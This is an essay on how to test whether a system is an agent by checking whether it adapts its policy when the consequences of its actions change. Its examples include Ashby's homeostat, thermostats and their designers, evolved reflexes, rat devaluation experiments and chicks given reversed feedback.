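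Later work has adopted this set-up. In *Math for AI safety* (2026), an agent "is told which intervention is in force and responds with a policy", and its regret is the difference in utility between the best policy and the one it chose. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an agent as a map from interventions to policies. In its example, a capable agent receives a "no wind" report but has been told that the wind measurement was changed. It stops repeating the report and answers from the general probability of wind or from the other measurements.

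These definitions assume that the system is always informed of the change. This simplifies proofs about what well-informed agents can do, and Hammond and colleagues similarly assume that every agent knows the parameters of the game. The assumption is less helpful for finding out whether something is an agent. A map from interventions to policies can be constant, so even the rock has one, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* needs a separate notion of robust capability to pick out agents that respond well. An unfamiliar system also has no labelled input for σ. If an experimenter tries to inform it of a change and its behaviour stays the same, she can't tell whether it ignored the information or never received it.

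### How long to wait

Even a system that clearly receives information about a change may not change its policy for a long time. In *Initial development of skill with a reversed bicycle*, Magnard, Macaulay and colleagues (2024) gave 20 people a bicycle with a gear that turned the front wheel left when the rider turned the handlebar right. The researchers explained the reversal and demonstrated how to ride. The riders then practised for ten minutes a day on eight weekdays, with the goal of riding 20 metres.

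Nobody managed to ride the reversed bicycle on the first day, when the average distance before practice was 1.5 metres. By the eighth day, ten riders had succeeded at the start of a session. Five more were still improving on the ninth. The last five had made little visible progress, but four of them now needed 3, 8, 11 and 13 more attempts to ride a normal bicycle than they had on the fifth day. Their old policy was breaking down before a new one had appeared. An experimenter who watched them only on the reversed bicycle would have concluded that they were not adapting.

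*The right way to ride the wrong bike* points out that in control theory the two bicycles differ only in sign and are equally controllable. Yet one rider needed eight months of daily practice. So no fixed waiting time will suit every system, and a failure to respond is always weaker evidence than a response.

Some systems may never settle on a final policy that the experimenter could measure. In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) study problems in which the best agents never stop learning. The experimenter could compare such an agent's average behaviour over long stretches before and after a change, but she would have to choose how long the stretches should be.

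The bicycle experiment also helps with the worry about mental notions. The riders knew about the reversal and could have explained it, yet on the first day they could not act on it. Magnard and colleagues found no correlation between riding performance and tests of mental flexibility or working memory, and they describe the learning as implicit. The criterion requires a causal route from the changed mechanism to the policy and enough time for the change to take effect. It doesn't require conscious knowledge, which was not enough for the riders to adapt.

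If the only sign that a system has been informed is that it adapts, then "it would adapt if informed" is true of everything. This problem does not arise in Theorem 1, because its second assumption is that agents respond appropriately to every intervention. In a real experiment, someone has to check separately whether information about the change reaches the system. This is easy for the slot-machine program, since an engineer can verify that the payouts reach its memory. For the rock, one can check that water from the wider pipe flows past it every day and that its size stays the same. The check is hardest for an unfamiliar system, when nobody knows which signals it can use.

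### Carey's objection

Ryan Carey's comment on the forum post by Kenton and colleagues contains a second objection besides the one about dividing a physical system into policy and mechanisms. This morning's turn of the shower handle can't be a cause of the rule that produced it. The rule must come from something earlier, such as the memory of yesterday's shower or the plumber's note. Carey concludes that only *representations* of an action's influence can cause a policy, never the influence itself. Representations can be wrong. If the plumber left the note in the wrong flat, a woman whose pipes were fine would turn the handle the wrong way. Carey asks when something inside a system counts as such a representation and how accurate it has to be, and doubts that these questions have objectively right answers. (Carey's other examples were reflexes and ants, for which Everitt's answer turns on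 evolution.)

Everitt replied that repetition supplies the division into policy and mechanisms, as in the bandit construction. But someone still has to specify the rounds and their variables, and a theorem by Abel and colleagues shows how much freedom this leaves. For any agent in any environment, there are infinitely many sets of simpler rules, none containing the agent itself, such that the agent behaves exactly as if it were switching among the rules in the set as its experience grows. They see "no real distinction between an agent and a policy". The slot-machine program can be described as a learner that switches between "always left" and "always right", or as a single policy that reads the whole history. It adapts only under the first description. Everitt's reply justifies choosing that description once the rounds are fixed, so it narrows Carey's first question but doesn't fully resolve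 it.

The construction shows that the criterion requires very little representation. The second-round rule takes the first payout as its input, and the program has to remember only whether it won. The experiment comes out the same whether or not this one bit represents the influence of the program's choice.

Richens and Everitt prove that a system needs much more to adapt well to many different changes. Their main theorem is that, in almost all environments of the kind they study, anyone who knows an agent's best policy under every change from a large class can reconstruct the causal graph and probabilities of everything that affects its utility. The method is to find the point where the policy switches. Suppose a program bets on whether a lamp is on, and the experimenter announces that she will switch the lamp off with probability *r* and otherwise leave it alone. If the lamp would normally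 be on with probability 0.8, betting "on" wins with probability 0.8(1 − *r*), so the program should change its bet when *r* passes 0.375. Someone who sees the bet change there can calculate the lamp's normal probability of being on.

This partly answers Carey's question about accuracy. When the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the reconstructed model is slightly wrong and may lack weak causal links. The error grows in proportion to the regret, and there is no threshold of accuracy at which the model starts to count. *General agents contain world models* (2025) similarly derives world models from flexible pursuit of goals, and argues that it is better to start from competence than to assume inner models, because competence can be measured.

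However, the theorem applies only to agents that can cope with changes to every variable in their environment, and whose decisions affect their utility directly rather than through the environment. The second restriction excludes the mouse, whose choice affects which square it ends up in, although Richens and Everitt expect the proof can be extended. More importantly for Carey's objection, a system can satisfy the adaptation criterion with a single change of policy, which may require hardly any model.

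### Degrees of adaptation

The woman in the shower, the cyclists and the slot-machine program all adapt, but at very different speeds and to different ranges of changes. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree and borrow four kinds of creature from Dennett. The names refer to Charles Darwin, the psychologist B. F. Skinner, the philosopher Karl Popper and the psychologist Richard Gregory. Each kind can be informed of a change in a different way:

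| Creature | Adapts by | How a change can reach the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | evolution | individuals with unsuitable policies leave fewer offspring |
| Skinnerian | experience | its own actions start to turn out differently |
| Popperian | planning | it works out the new consequences before acting |
| Gregorian | learning from others | somebody tells or shows it |

Repeated trials are enough to inform a Skinnerian creature. A single Darwinian creature would learn nothing from them, so the experimenter would have to look for adaptation in its descendants. A Gregorian creature may need only to be told of the change in a sentence, although the cyclists show that people are not Gregorian in everything they do. MacDermott and colleagues put language models at the Gregorian level, partly because users can teach them things in a prompt. This raises the question of how a network with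 fixed weights can learn.

Their illustration compares a human who notices the cold and puts on a coat with a species that grows warmer fur over many generations. If the species is the system, growing warmer fur is a change of policy. Putting on the coat may not be a change of policy, since a person who always does so in cold weather is responding to an input.

MacDermott and colleagues also suggest measuring the speed of adaptation with interventions on different timescales, and its effectiveness by comparing how well the system does with and without the intervention. One can also count the changes in environment and in goal that the system copes with. A system can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another. Magnard and colleagues tested four people who had practised on the reversed bicycle for at least 12 hours over eight weeks. They had adapted effectively, since they rode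 both bicycles without a failed attempt, but they had not adapted quickly. They also steered the normal bicycle less steadily than the novices had before any practice on the reversed one.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* builds a graded notion, "functional agency", on the criterion. Besides adapting, a system must generate actions directed at some objective, and it must have an outcome model, which represents how actions relate to outcomes. Each condition has levels. Actions can be reactive (based on the current reading), stateful (based on a summary of the past) or epistemic (based on flexible knowledge and beliefs). An outcome model can contain correlations, the effects of interventions, or counterfactuals about what would have happened otherwise. Adaptation can be contextual, when behaviour varies with circumstances, parametric, when the system updates the rule that links states to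 actions, or reflective, when it reconsiders how it learns. The 2025 paper classifies five systems:

| System | Actions | Outcome model | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | reactive | none | none |
| Self-driving car | stateful | interventions | contextual |
| Robotic gripper | stateful | interventions | parametric |
| Language model | stateful | correlations | contextual |
| Human | epistemic | counterfactuals | reflective |

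Functional agency defines adaptation as a response to changes in the outcome model, which fits Carey's point that only representations can cause a policy. But this definition requires someone to decide what counts as an outcome model, which an experimenter using the original criterion can leave open.

The lowest level of adaptation requires less than the criterion does. A self-driving car that slows down in the rain adapts contextually, but it may be applying the same rule to wet and dry roads. A gripper that changes its grip after one of its fingers weakens meets the criterion more clearly, because the same movement now has a different effect and the gripper has revised its rule to account for this.

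## Thermostats, reflexes and evolution: when the maker adapts

Unlike the rock in the pipe, a thermostat reacts to its surroundings. Suppose a resident sets one to 20 degrees, so that it turns the heater on when the room is colder than that and off when it is warmer. An electrician then rewires the heater so that it cools. When the room is at 18 degrees, the thermostat turns the heater on, the temperature falls to 17 and then to 16, and the heater keeps running however cold the room gets. On a hot afternoon, the thermostat turns the heater off, even though running it would now cool the room.

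The thermostat is following the same rule as before the rewiring. Nobody can excuse it by saying that it was never informed, because its sensor registers the falling temperature minute by minute. It has no part that could use this information to change the rule, so waiting longer won't help. Kenton and colleagues conclude that an existing thermostat is not an agent, which is a firmer answer than thermostats usually get. (Dennett treats them as a borderline case.)

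Kenton and colleagues also conclude that "the thermostat with its creation process is an agent", because the designers would probably have built the thermostat differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room. They use "creation process" to mean the design, evolution or training that produced a system and its policy.

An experimenter could test this larger system by treating each model year as one run. Every year a company designs a thermostat, sells it and hears from its customers. If all heaters started cooling rooms instead of warming them, the next year's thermostat would turn them on above 20 degrees instead of below. If customers came to prefer 16 degrees, the company would lower the standard setting. It would have no reason to lower it if the thermostat's switch were connected to nothing. The arrow from the customers' comfort to the thermostat's rule is therefore terminal,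 and Algorithm 2 labels the switching a decision and the comfort a utility.

Kenton and colleagues think that detecting goal-directed behaviour often requires looking at how a system was made, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. They admit that this requirement may seem inconvenient.

### The homeostat

A machine not much more sophisticated than a thermostat can correct a reversed connection by itself. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built one, the homeostat, in the 1940s and described it in *Design for a Brain* (1952). It has four connected units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. When a magnet turns away from its central position, its unit sends out a current proportional to the displacement. This current pushes the other units' magnets and can also push the unit's own. Depending on how the currents' strength and direction are set,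 displaced magnets either return to the centre or swing further and further out.

Each unit also has a stepping switch with 25 positions that set the strength and direction of the current. Ashby took the values from a published table of random numbers. When a magnet swings about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closes and the switch moves from one position to the next until the magnet comes back. The four switches together have 390,625 combinations.

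In one trial, Ashby fed a single unit's output back into itself. At first the magnet returned to the centre after a push. The operator then reversed the polarity of the connection, so the current that had pulled the magnet back now drove it away. The magnet ran past its limit, the switch moved one step, and the new setting happened to work. After a second reversal, three settings failed before a fourth brought the magnet back. In another trial, with two units, the operator reversed the first unit's effect on the second. The first unit's switch settled on a position that reversed the second unit's effect on the first, which cancelled the change.

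Ashby compares the homeostat with an automatic pilot, which corrects an aeroplane's roll as a thermostat corrects temperature. If a mechanic connects the ailerons in reverse, the automatic pilot makes every roll worse and "would persist in its wrong action to the very end". A homeostat in its place would also make the roll worse at first. Once the plane had tilted far enough, the homeostat's switches would start to move, trying settings until one levelled the plane, though it might not find one in time.

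The homeostat also coped with changes that nobody had thought of when it was built. Ashby joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre, so that they could move only together. The machine became unstable and searched until it found settings that made it stable again. When the operator removed the fibre, the machine became unstable again, so the new settings had depended on the fibre.

The homeostat adapts by the one-sentence definition. It also passes the formal test, but showing this takes more care, because the second condition requires the response to stop once the unit's output no longer affects the magnet. Suppose the experimenter disconnects the output and holds the magnet in place by hand. If she holds it at the centre, the switch stays where it is. If she holds it far out, the switch keeps stepping through all its positions without favouring any of them. If she starts the switch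 at a random position in each trial, she will find it in each of the 25 positions equally often, wherever she holds the magnet. Algorithm 1 compares these probabilities, so it detects no response.

The homeostat can count as an agent under this criterion even though it can't work out in advance which setting will help. It tries settings one after another until one works. The criterion doesn't require foresight, and a Skinnerian creature also learns by trying things. The goal is arguably Ashby's, because he chose the 45-degree limit, though Principia Cybernetica Web's encyclopedia entry *Homeostat* states only that such limits can be interpreted as a goal. But the mouse didn't choose to like cheese either, and the criterion is about the policy, which the homeostat finds for itself.

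Anyone who accepts the criterion should therefore accept that the homeostat is an agent, although its only goal concerns the angles of four magnets. If this conclusion seems absurd, the criterion is at fault, because the homeostat is a fair test of it. Kenton and colleagues present their definition as a possible elaboration of the cybernetic view that agents adapt their behaviour to achieve an objective, and they cite Ashby, who built the homeostat, for that view.

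Ashby also recognized that an observer who counts the switch positions among the machine's variables sees one fixed law, while an observer who watches only the magnets sees one way of behaving replace another. The woman in the shower could be described in the same two ways, and the solution here is the same. The switch position belongs to the policy because it carries over from one disturbance to the next.

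### Parameters that shift together without a goal

The homeostat's settings change when its connections change, but many things without goals also have properties that change together. On a hot day, for example, the pendulum of a clock gets longer and the oil in its gears gets thinner. The experimenter can easily exclude this case by lengthening the pendulum by hand and keeping everything else the same. The oil doesn't change, so she draws no arrow between them.

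Other physical systems have real arrows between their mechanisms. A river that flows into a lake, for example, affects the lake's level. If engineers dig the lake's outlet deeper, the lake falls, the river drops more steeply at its mouth, and over the years it cuts a deeper bed and carries rainwater differently. A mechanism upstream has responded to a mechanism downstream, just as the mouse's decision rule responded to the placement of the cheese.

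The river fails the second condition for a terminal edge. Suppose the engineers install pumps that keep the lake at a fixed level whatever the river brings. The river then has no effect on the lake, but it still cuts a deeper bed if they fix the level lower. It ends up with a particular kind of bed, whereas the homeostat's switch is no more likely to end up in one position than another once its unit's output has no effect.

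This condition isn't guaranteed to exclude every goalless system, so the theorem also needs its fourth assumption, that only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges. Kenton and colleagues describe this assumption as a weak form of the usual principle that mechanisms are independent, which means that changing one mechanism doesn't change the others and knowing one gives no knowledge of the others.

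An installed thermostat violates only the second part of the principle. Rewiring the heater doesn't change the thermostat, but someone who finds an old thermostat on a rubbish tip can infer from its wiring that the heaters of its day produced heat. This is possible because its designers adapted it to those heaters. If we include the designers in the system, the first part fails too, because a lasting change to heaters would lead them to change thermostats. Kenton and colleagues conclude that methods relying on the principle are safe only for data from systems without agents, and they expect problems with sociological data, for example.

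### Reflexes and ants

Evolution also fits organisms to their surroundings without anyone rewiring them. Sterelny and Griffiths give the example of the eye-blink reflex in *Sex and Death* (1999). The reflex exists because it increased our ancestors' fitness by protecting their eyes. If closing the eyelids had tended to injure the eye, we would presumably have inherited some other response.

In a comment on the forum post by Kenton and colleagues, Ryan Carey asked whether a spinal reflex, such as pulling a hand away from a hot stove, is a policy at all, and whether an ant goes into battle because something inside it represents a wish to protect its queen. Tom Everitt replied that humans would have evolved a different reflex in another world, so the one we have "reflects an agentic decision by evolution". He compared the reflex to a thermostat, which "inherits its agency from the humans that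 designed it", and gave the same answer for the ant.

The ant shows how far the adapting process can be from the animal. Workers in many species leave no offspring, so fighting cannot directly affect a worker's own reproduction. Fighting spreads because colonies whose workers fight are more likely to keep their queens, which produce the next generation. If raiders instead killed the queen of any colony that resisted and left the others alone, colonies with docile workers would found more new colonies. After enough generations the species would have workers that did not fight, even though no individual ant had changed its policy.

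Everitt's reply then distinguishes these cases from what he calls "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves and don't merely inherit agency from the process that made them. A human is a proper agent because humans can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. An ant probably isn't quite one. Everitt offered the distinction as a half-developed idea. Surprisingly, it seems to make the homeostat a proper agent, because the homeostat readjusts without being rebuilt, while the far more complicated ant may not be one.

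The consequence is less strange if "proper" describes a policy rather than a whole creature. The woman in the shower revised her rule for turning the handle within a few mornings, which makes the rule her own in Everitt's sense, even though her reflex to blink at a fly is inherited. Likewise, an ant that fights by instinct may still learn a new route to food.

Some very small creatures change their responses within their lifetimes. Ashby quotes the zoologist Herbert Jennings's account of *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that lives in a tube. When Jennings sent a cloud of carmine grains at one, it first bent aside, then briefly reversed the water current that carried food to its mouth, and finally contracted into its tube. When it came out and met the carmine again, it contracted at once. After many repetitions it broke loose and swam away. This shows that *Stentor* can change its response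 to the same stimulus. But Jennings did not change what bending or contracting would achieve, so his observations do not show that it changes its response because of the consequences.

### From an adapting process to its product

The thermostat's design process adapts. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues classify the thermostat together with this process as an agent, but deny that the thermostat alone is one. Everitt's phrase "inherits its agency" goes further by suggesting that the thermostat itself is an agent, since to inherit something is normally to have it.

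The inference is weak in general, because a whole can have a property that its parts lack. A potter would make a jug with higher sides if water tended to climb, but nobody thinks the jug is an agent. Even the rock in the pipe can pass the test with the right history. Suppose a plumber picked it from a quarry because it was the right size to reduce the flow. The plumber would have picked a bigger rock for a wider pipe, so the rock and the plumber together pass. An identical rock that rolled into an identical pipe fails. This difference in how the rocks got there is real and worth knowing, but neither rock will do anything if the pipe widens tomorrow.

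Commenting on the post by Kenton and colleagues, Roman Leventov objected that most readers think of agents as physical systems. Some theories of what exists treat a thermostat and the history of its design as a single object extended through time, but Leventov expected most people to find this highly counterintuitive. He suggested calling systems that satisfy the definition "consequentialists" and leaving "agent" to its existing meanings. A new name would avoid some misunderstandings, but it wouldn't settle whether the consequentialist is the thermostat, its designers or the two together.

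An older philosophical account largely avoids this problem by describing behaviour instead of classifying systems. Koons (1998), in *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation*, attributes it to Charles Taylor and Larry Wright. On their account, a behaviour occurs for the sake of a goal if it meets two conditions:

1. The behaviour tends to bring about the goal.
2. The behaviour occurs *because* it tends to bring about the goal.

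An ordinary thermostat's switching meets both conditions. Turning on the heater tends to warm the room, and the thermostat turns it on because the designers knew that it would. We can therefore say that the thermostat turns on the heater in order to warm the room, without implying that it adapts or is an agent. The accidental rock meets only the first condition, while the rock that the plumber chose meets both if we count blocking a pipe as behaviour.

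The second condition is close to the adaptation criterion. If a behaviour occurs because of its effect, we would usually expect it not to occur if it had a different effect. The two accounts differ when the electrician rewires the heater. Turning it on no longer tends to warm the room, so the first condition fails, and by this formula the switching no longer occurs for the sake of warmth. The thermostat and its design process together are still an agent by the adaptation criterion, because the company would still adapt.

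Nissen, in *Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior*, objects that Wright's account is wrong even about intentional human action, which Wright took to have this causal pattern. The plumber's misdelivered note suggests one way it could be wrong. A woman who reads the note turns the handle the wrong way in order to get warm water, although turning it that way doesn't tend to produce any. She acts on what she believes about the effects of turning it. The adaptation criterion handles her case better because it depends on what she would do once she found out how the handle works, and she would soon turn it the other way.

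### Does selection explain the traits of individuals?

A designer can change a particular thermostat by swapping two wires. Natural selection changes a species because some individuals leave more offspring than others, and it needn't alter any of them. In 1984 the philosopher Elliott Sober argued that selection therefore explains facts about populations but not the traits of individuals. He compared it to a classroom that admits only children who can read at third-grade level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room can read at that level, but not why Sam, one of the children, can. The explanation for that lies in how Sam learned to read.

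Helgeson (2013) points out in *What selection can and cannot explain* that Sober denied that selection can explain why an individual has its traits "rather than the very same individual having different traits", but did not deny that it can explain why individuals with those traits exist.

Karen Neander replied that Sober had considered only a single round of selection. Selection is cumulative, with each round starting from what earlier rounds preserved, so it helps build complicated traits that would otherwise never have appeared. According to Neander, if selection helps explain how eyes came to exist, it also helps explain why a particular person has them.

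*The Negative View of Natural Selection* defends Sober against a related argument. On this argument, selection for thumbs helped Sam's ancestors to reproduce, so it helps to explain why Sam exists, and anything that helps to explain why he exists also helps to explain why he has thumbs. But by the same reasoning, selection for the appendix would help to explain Sam's thumbs, because it also helped his ancestors to reproduce. This reply seems right, but it doesn't answer Neander's point about cumulative selection, since selection for the appendix did nothing to build a thumb.

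Both sides need a view about whether Sam would have been born with different traits, or a different child would have been born, if Sam's ancestors had lived under different selection. Philosophers widely agreed that Sober's answer depends on a theory of what makes someone the same individual in different possible circumstances. Helgeson, in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection*, argues that the opposite answer depends on one just as much. The disagreement is conceptual, so no experiment can settle it.

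The adaptation criterion faces the same difficulty because it depends on whether a system would adapt *its* policy. Suppose blinking had harmed our ancestors' eyes. Mr Jones might now have a different reflex, or someone else might exist in his place. In that second case, the reflex is not a policy that Mr Jones would have changed. Either way, humans as a species would have a different reflex, and that is all an experimenter could establish by watching generations of a species. Everitt's inference from evolution to the individual's reflex requires something closer to Neander's position in the dispute.

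The homeostat also works by selection, but it avoids the difficulty because it selects among the settings of one machine, so the same machine clearly had first one policy and then another. Sam's school would resemble the homeostat if, instead of turning children away, it tried one teaching method after another on Sam until one worked.

### Evolution or the organism as the agent

Everitt credits evolution with the decision behind a reflex, but one can also start from the same history of selection and credit the organism. *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* quotes the philosopher Samir Okasha, who wrote in 2018 that in agential thinking about organisms the "telos", or goal, "belongs to an evolved organism". For Okasha, treating an organism as agent-like is meant to capture the fact that its evolved traits are adaptive and so promote its survival and reproduction.

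Evolution itself is hard to treat as a single agent under the formal test. Algorithm 2 groups decisions by the utilities they serve. Ants' fighting serves ant reproduction, and anteaters' long tongues serve anteater reproduction. No single utility connects the two, so the algorithm would find at least one agent for each species, and "evolution" would be a collective name for them.

These agents would also differ greatly from the ones in the theorem. A population can respond to a change only if suitable variants happen to arise, and it may die out first. Traits that don't affect reproduction can also become more or less common by chance, which is the kind of unmotivated switch that the third assumption rules out. An experimenter could still detect a strong response to selection, but the theorem would not guarantee that all her labels are correct.

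*The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* describes behaviour by the formula *B* = *f*(Γ), where Γ contains everything the organism senses and *f* is the rule that turns this into behaviour *B*. Kenton and colleagues call this rule a policy. The paper argues that if natural selection explains why the organism has this rule, the organism isn't the cause of its own behaviour "any more than a robot lawnmower" is. The biologist Ernst Mayr made a similar comparison in 1961, when he described migrating birds and animals that flee from predators as acting purposefully because they "have been programmed to do so".

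This doesn't rule out proper agents such as humans, even though their ability to learn evolved. Evolution can be responsible for that ability without being responsible for whatever they work out, as the homeostat shows. Ashby built a machine that searches, but he took the values of its settings from a random table and thought of the glass fibre only after the machine was finished. He is responsible for the machine's ability to adapt, but not for the policy it found when the fibre was attached. Similarly, evolution gave the woman in the shower her ability to learn, but her ancestors had no plumbing, and she worked out the reversed handle herself.

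*The Deliberation Model* similarly accepts that if an organism behaves adaptively in an environment unlike any in its species' past, selection can't have shaped that particular response. But the paper locates agency in what it calls deliberation, which occurs when an organism's inherited goals leave several courses of action open and it settles on one. Suppose a mouse has cheese on one side and a warm nest on the other, and its inherited preferences don't rank them. On the deliberation model, the mouse's choice between them is a better sign of agency than its reliable pursuit of cheese. The adaptation criterion can't detect such a choice, because the choice needn't depend on any change in the consequences. Theorem 1 even assumes that agents break ties in a fixed order.

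### The price of inherited agency

Inherited agency is most useful for explaining why the thermostat fits its surroundings. The thermostat turns on a heater at temperatures that people find uncomfortably cold, which would be a remarkable coincidence if nobody had adapted it to heaters and people. Someone who studied only the installed thermostat would find that it never changes its rule, but would miss why the rule is a good one.

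But the same explanation works for nearly everything that people have made or selection has shaped. A cutler would make spoons differently if soup behaved like sand, and the heart would probably have evolved differently if blood were as thick as honey. So the spoon belongs to an agent that includes the cutler, and the heart to one that includes its evolutionary history. The chain can also extend further back, since evolution produced the thermostat's designers.

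One can accept all this and fairly reply that being part of an agent means little, since a fingernail is part of a person but doesn't want anything. This reply concedes, though, that the enlarged test no longer separates agents from other things with a purpose. If spoons, hearts and thermostats all pass along with their makers, then passing shows only that something has a purpose. That is useful to know, and close to what Wright's formula was meant to capture, but most people expect more from a test for agents.

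A trait can keep its evolved purpose after it stops being useful. Sterelny and Griffiths describe the human appendix as an adaptation that is no longer adaptive, since humans no longer need to digest cellulose. Like the thermostat on the rewired heater, it suits conditions that have passed. Its history of selection explains why we have it, but gives no reason to expect it to do anything useful now.

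A better way to limit inherited agency is to state how quickly the system adapts. MacDermott and colleagues proposed interventions on different timescales, which can also give a separate verdict for each timescale. The homeostat adapts while the operator watches. Thermostats adapt from one model year to the next, and ants' fighting habits adapt over many generations. MacDermott and colleagues rank a human above a fish and a fish above a thermostat, which suggests that they give even the thermostat a little agency.

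The right timescale depends on what someone wants to predict. If the electrician rewires the heater tonight, a resident who wants to know whether the house will be warm tomorrow should consider the thermostat alone, and should expect the house to be cold. A manufacturer who wants to know what thermostats will be like in ten years has to include the people who design them.

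## The same test in animal learning experiments

Long before *Discovering Agents*, psychologists changed the consequences of animals' actions to find out why the animals performed them. They call an action goal-directed if the animal performs it because it expects a certain outcome and wants that outcome, and a habit if a familiar situation triggers it whether or not the animal still wants the outcome. When a rat presses a lever that delivers food, the action could be either kind, and the two look alike until the consequences of pressing change.

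*Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* explains that goal-directed action combines knowledge of what an action causes with the value of the outcome. Each has a standard manipulation. In contingency degradation, a rat learns to press a lever for pellets, and then pellets start to arrive just as often when it doesn't press. In outcome devaluation, the experimenter makes the pellets unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by injecting it with lithium chloride so that it becomes ill after eating them.

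In the causal model, pressing the lever is the decision, the delivery of a pellet is a chance variable, and the pellet's worth to the rat is the utility. Contingency degradation changes the mechanism for delivery so that delivery no longer depends on pressing, just as the conveyor belt changed the effect of the mouse's choice of direction. Devaluation changes the utility's mechanism, as moving the cheese did.

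Pressing takes effort, so a rat that presses for food should press less after either change. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes this result for contingency degradation. But a rat that gets free food may also press less because it is full. A better design uses two levers that produce different foods and weakens the link between pressing and food for only one of them, because a rat that was merely full or distracted would press both less. *Long-term effects of THC exposure on reward learning and motivated behavior* used this design over ten days of training.

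### Devaluation in rats

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave hungry rats one food for pressing a lever and another food free. They then gave some rats an aversion to the food they had earned, and the others an aversion to the free food. When the rats could press the lever again, now without getting any food, those with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the others. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

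The lever produced nothing during the test, so the rats could not discover by pressing it that it led to food they now disliked. They had to combine what they had learned about the lever while the food was good with what they had since learned about the food. In Dennett's terms, they behaved like Popperian creatures, which work out new consequences before acting.

The free food served much the same purpose as the second condition for a terminal edge, which requires that the response stop when the decision has no effects. Pressing had never affected the supply of free food. If illness had simply made the rats sluggish or averse to the box, both groups should have slowed down equally. The rats that disliked the food they had earned by pressing slowed down more, so the extra drop depended on what pressing had produced.

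### Overtraining

Rats with more training often fail this test. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* reproduces data from rats that had earned either 120 or 360 rewards before the experimenters devalued the food. At the start of the test, devaluation clearly reduced pressing only in the rats with less training. Bouton (2021) writes in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* that a rat pressing out of habit continues even though it would reject the pellet if offered it.

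*Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* tested the same 13 rats twice. Each trial started when a lever slid into the box. After one training session, the rats passed the test, pressing less for a food they had just eaten their fill of. After six sessions, they failed it, pressing for the food regardless.

However, the amount of practice doesn't determine the result. Bouton's laboratory trained rats to press a lever during a 30-second tone. After 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, the rats still pressed less when the food was devalued. By comparison, rats that press freely for long periods can form a habit after around 360 rewarded presses. In the tone experiment, the food was unpredictable because about half the tones ended without it. When every tone brought food, rats with the same number of rewards formed a habit. Bouton suggests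 that animals stop attending to what they are doing once they can fully predict the reward.

*Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* reports the reverse order, in which rats showed no effect of devaluation after two or eight sessions but did after sixteen. According to Bouton, moving a rat to a different box or giving it unexpected rewards can also make its habitual pressing goal-directed again. The result of a single test therefore applies only to the action tested, at that stage of training and in that place.

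An animal can fail the devaluation test and still meet the adaptation criterion. The rats that had earned 360 rewards also pressed less and less once pressing stopped producing food, so their policy changed with its consequences. The devaluation test is stricter because the animal must adjust before it has experienced the new result of its action. A habit may be a policy that adapts only through experience, which the criterion allows.

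### Two actions by the same rats

Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order. Half pressed a lever and then pulled a chain, and half did the reverse. After 15 sessions with water as the reward, the rats had one session with sugar water. Eight rats received lithium chloride immediately afterwards. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar.

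The next day, neither action produced anything. The immediately injected rats performed the second action less often than the other rats did, but they performed the first just as often. By this test, they had adapted the second action to the loss of their reward but not the first, although both had led to the same drink.

When the sugar water returned in a later session, these rats soon cut back on both actions. In a second experiment, letting rats taste the sugar again before the test was enough to reduce the first action. Apparently a rat that fell ill after drinking sugar water may not learn that it dislikes the drink until it next tastes it. Hunger works similarly. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues found in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* that making rats less hungry did not detectably change their pressing unless they had previously eaten the pellets when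 less hungry. In both cases the rats had a goal but had not yet learned that its value had changed, so the experimenter had not met the condition that the system be informed.

The action that changed first may be worse evidence of a goal. Balleine and colleagues think that a Pavlovian process, in which an animal reacts to cues associated with a reward, influences actions performed just before the reward arrives. They think the value that the rat has learned from experience controls the earlier action. To find out whether the quick change depended on what the second action achieved, an experimenter would have to repeat the devaluation with that action disconnected from the sugar.

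### Chicks that chased their food away

In *An approach through the looking-glass*, Hershberger (1986) reversed the effect of walking on a chick's distance from food. He put 40 hungry chicks, four days old when training began, one at a time into a straight alley with a food cup that moved when they did. For 20 chicks, the cup moved in the same direction as the chick and twice as far. A chick that took a five-centimetre step towards the cup was then five centimetres further from it. To reach a cup 20 centimetres away, it had to walk 20 centimetres in the opposite direction while the cup caught up. For the 20 control chicks, the cup moved only half as far as the chick, so they could reach it by walking twice the usual distance.

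In each condition, the cup moved alone for half the chicks and with everything else they could see for the other half. Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days and a minute per trial to reach the food.

| What moved | Success when it moved twice as far as the chick | Success when it moved half as far |
|---|---|---|
| The cup and its surroundings | 22% | 94% |
| The cup alone | 35% | 99% |

The chicks for whom walking was reversed were strong enough and interested enough to reach the food. When Hershberger turned off the apparatus at the end, every group succeeded on at least 96 percent of trials. While it was on, five of the ten chicks whose surroundings moved twice as far as they did never managed four successes in a row, even when they started 7.6 centimetres from the cup.

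On Hershberger's account, a chick chooses which object to approach, and a feedback loop moves its legs so that the object looms larger. When the loop is reversed, the same process drives the object away. The chick can still have the goal of reaching the cup even though the rule controlling its legs doesn't adapt. Hershberger notes that a self-reorganizing machine of the kind Ashby described could correct such a reversal, and that the chicks might eventually have done so too. They showed no sign of it after 100 trials, but this was much less practice than one cyclist needed for the reversed bicycle, so the experiment can't establish that chicks can't learn to correct the reversal.

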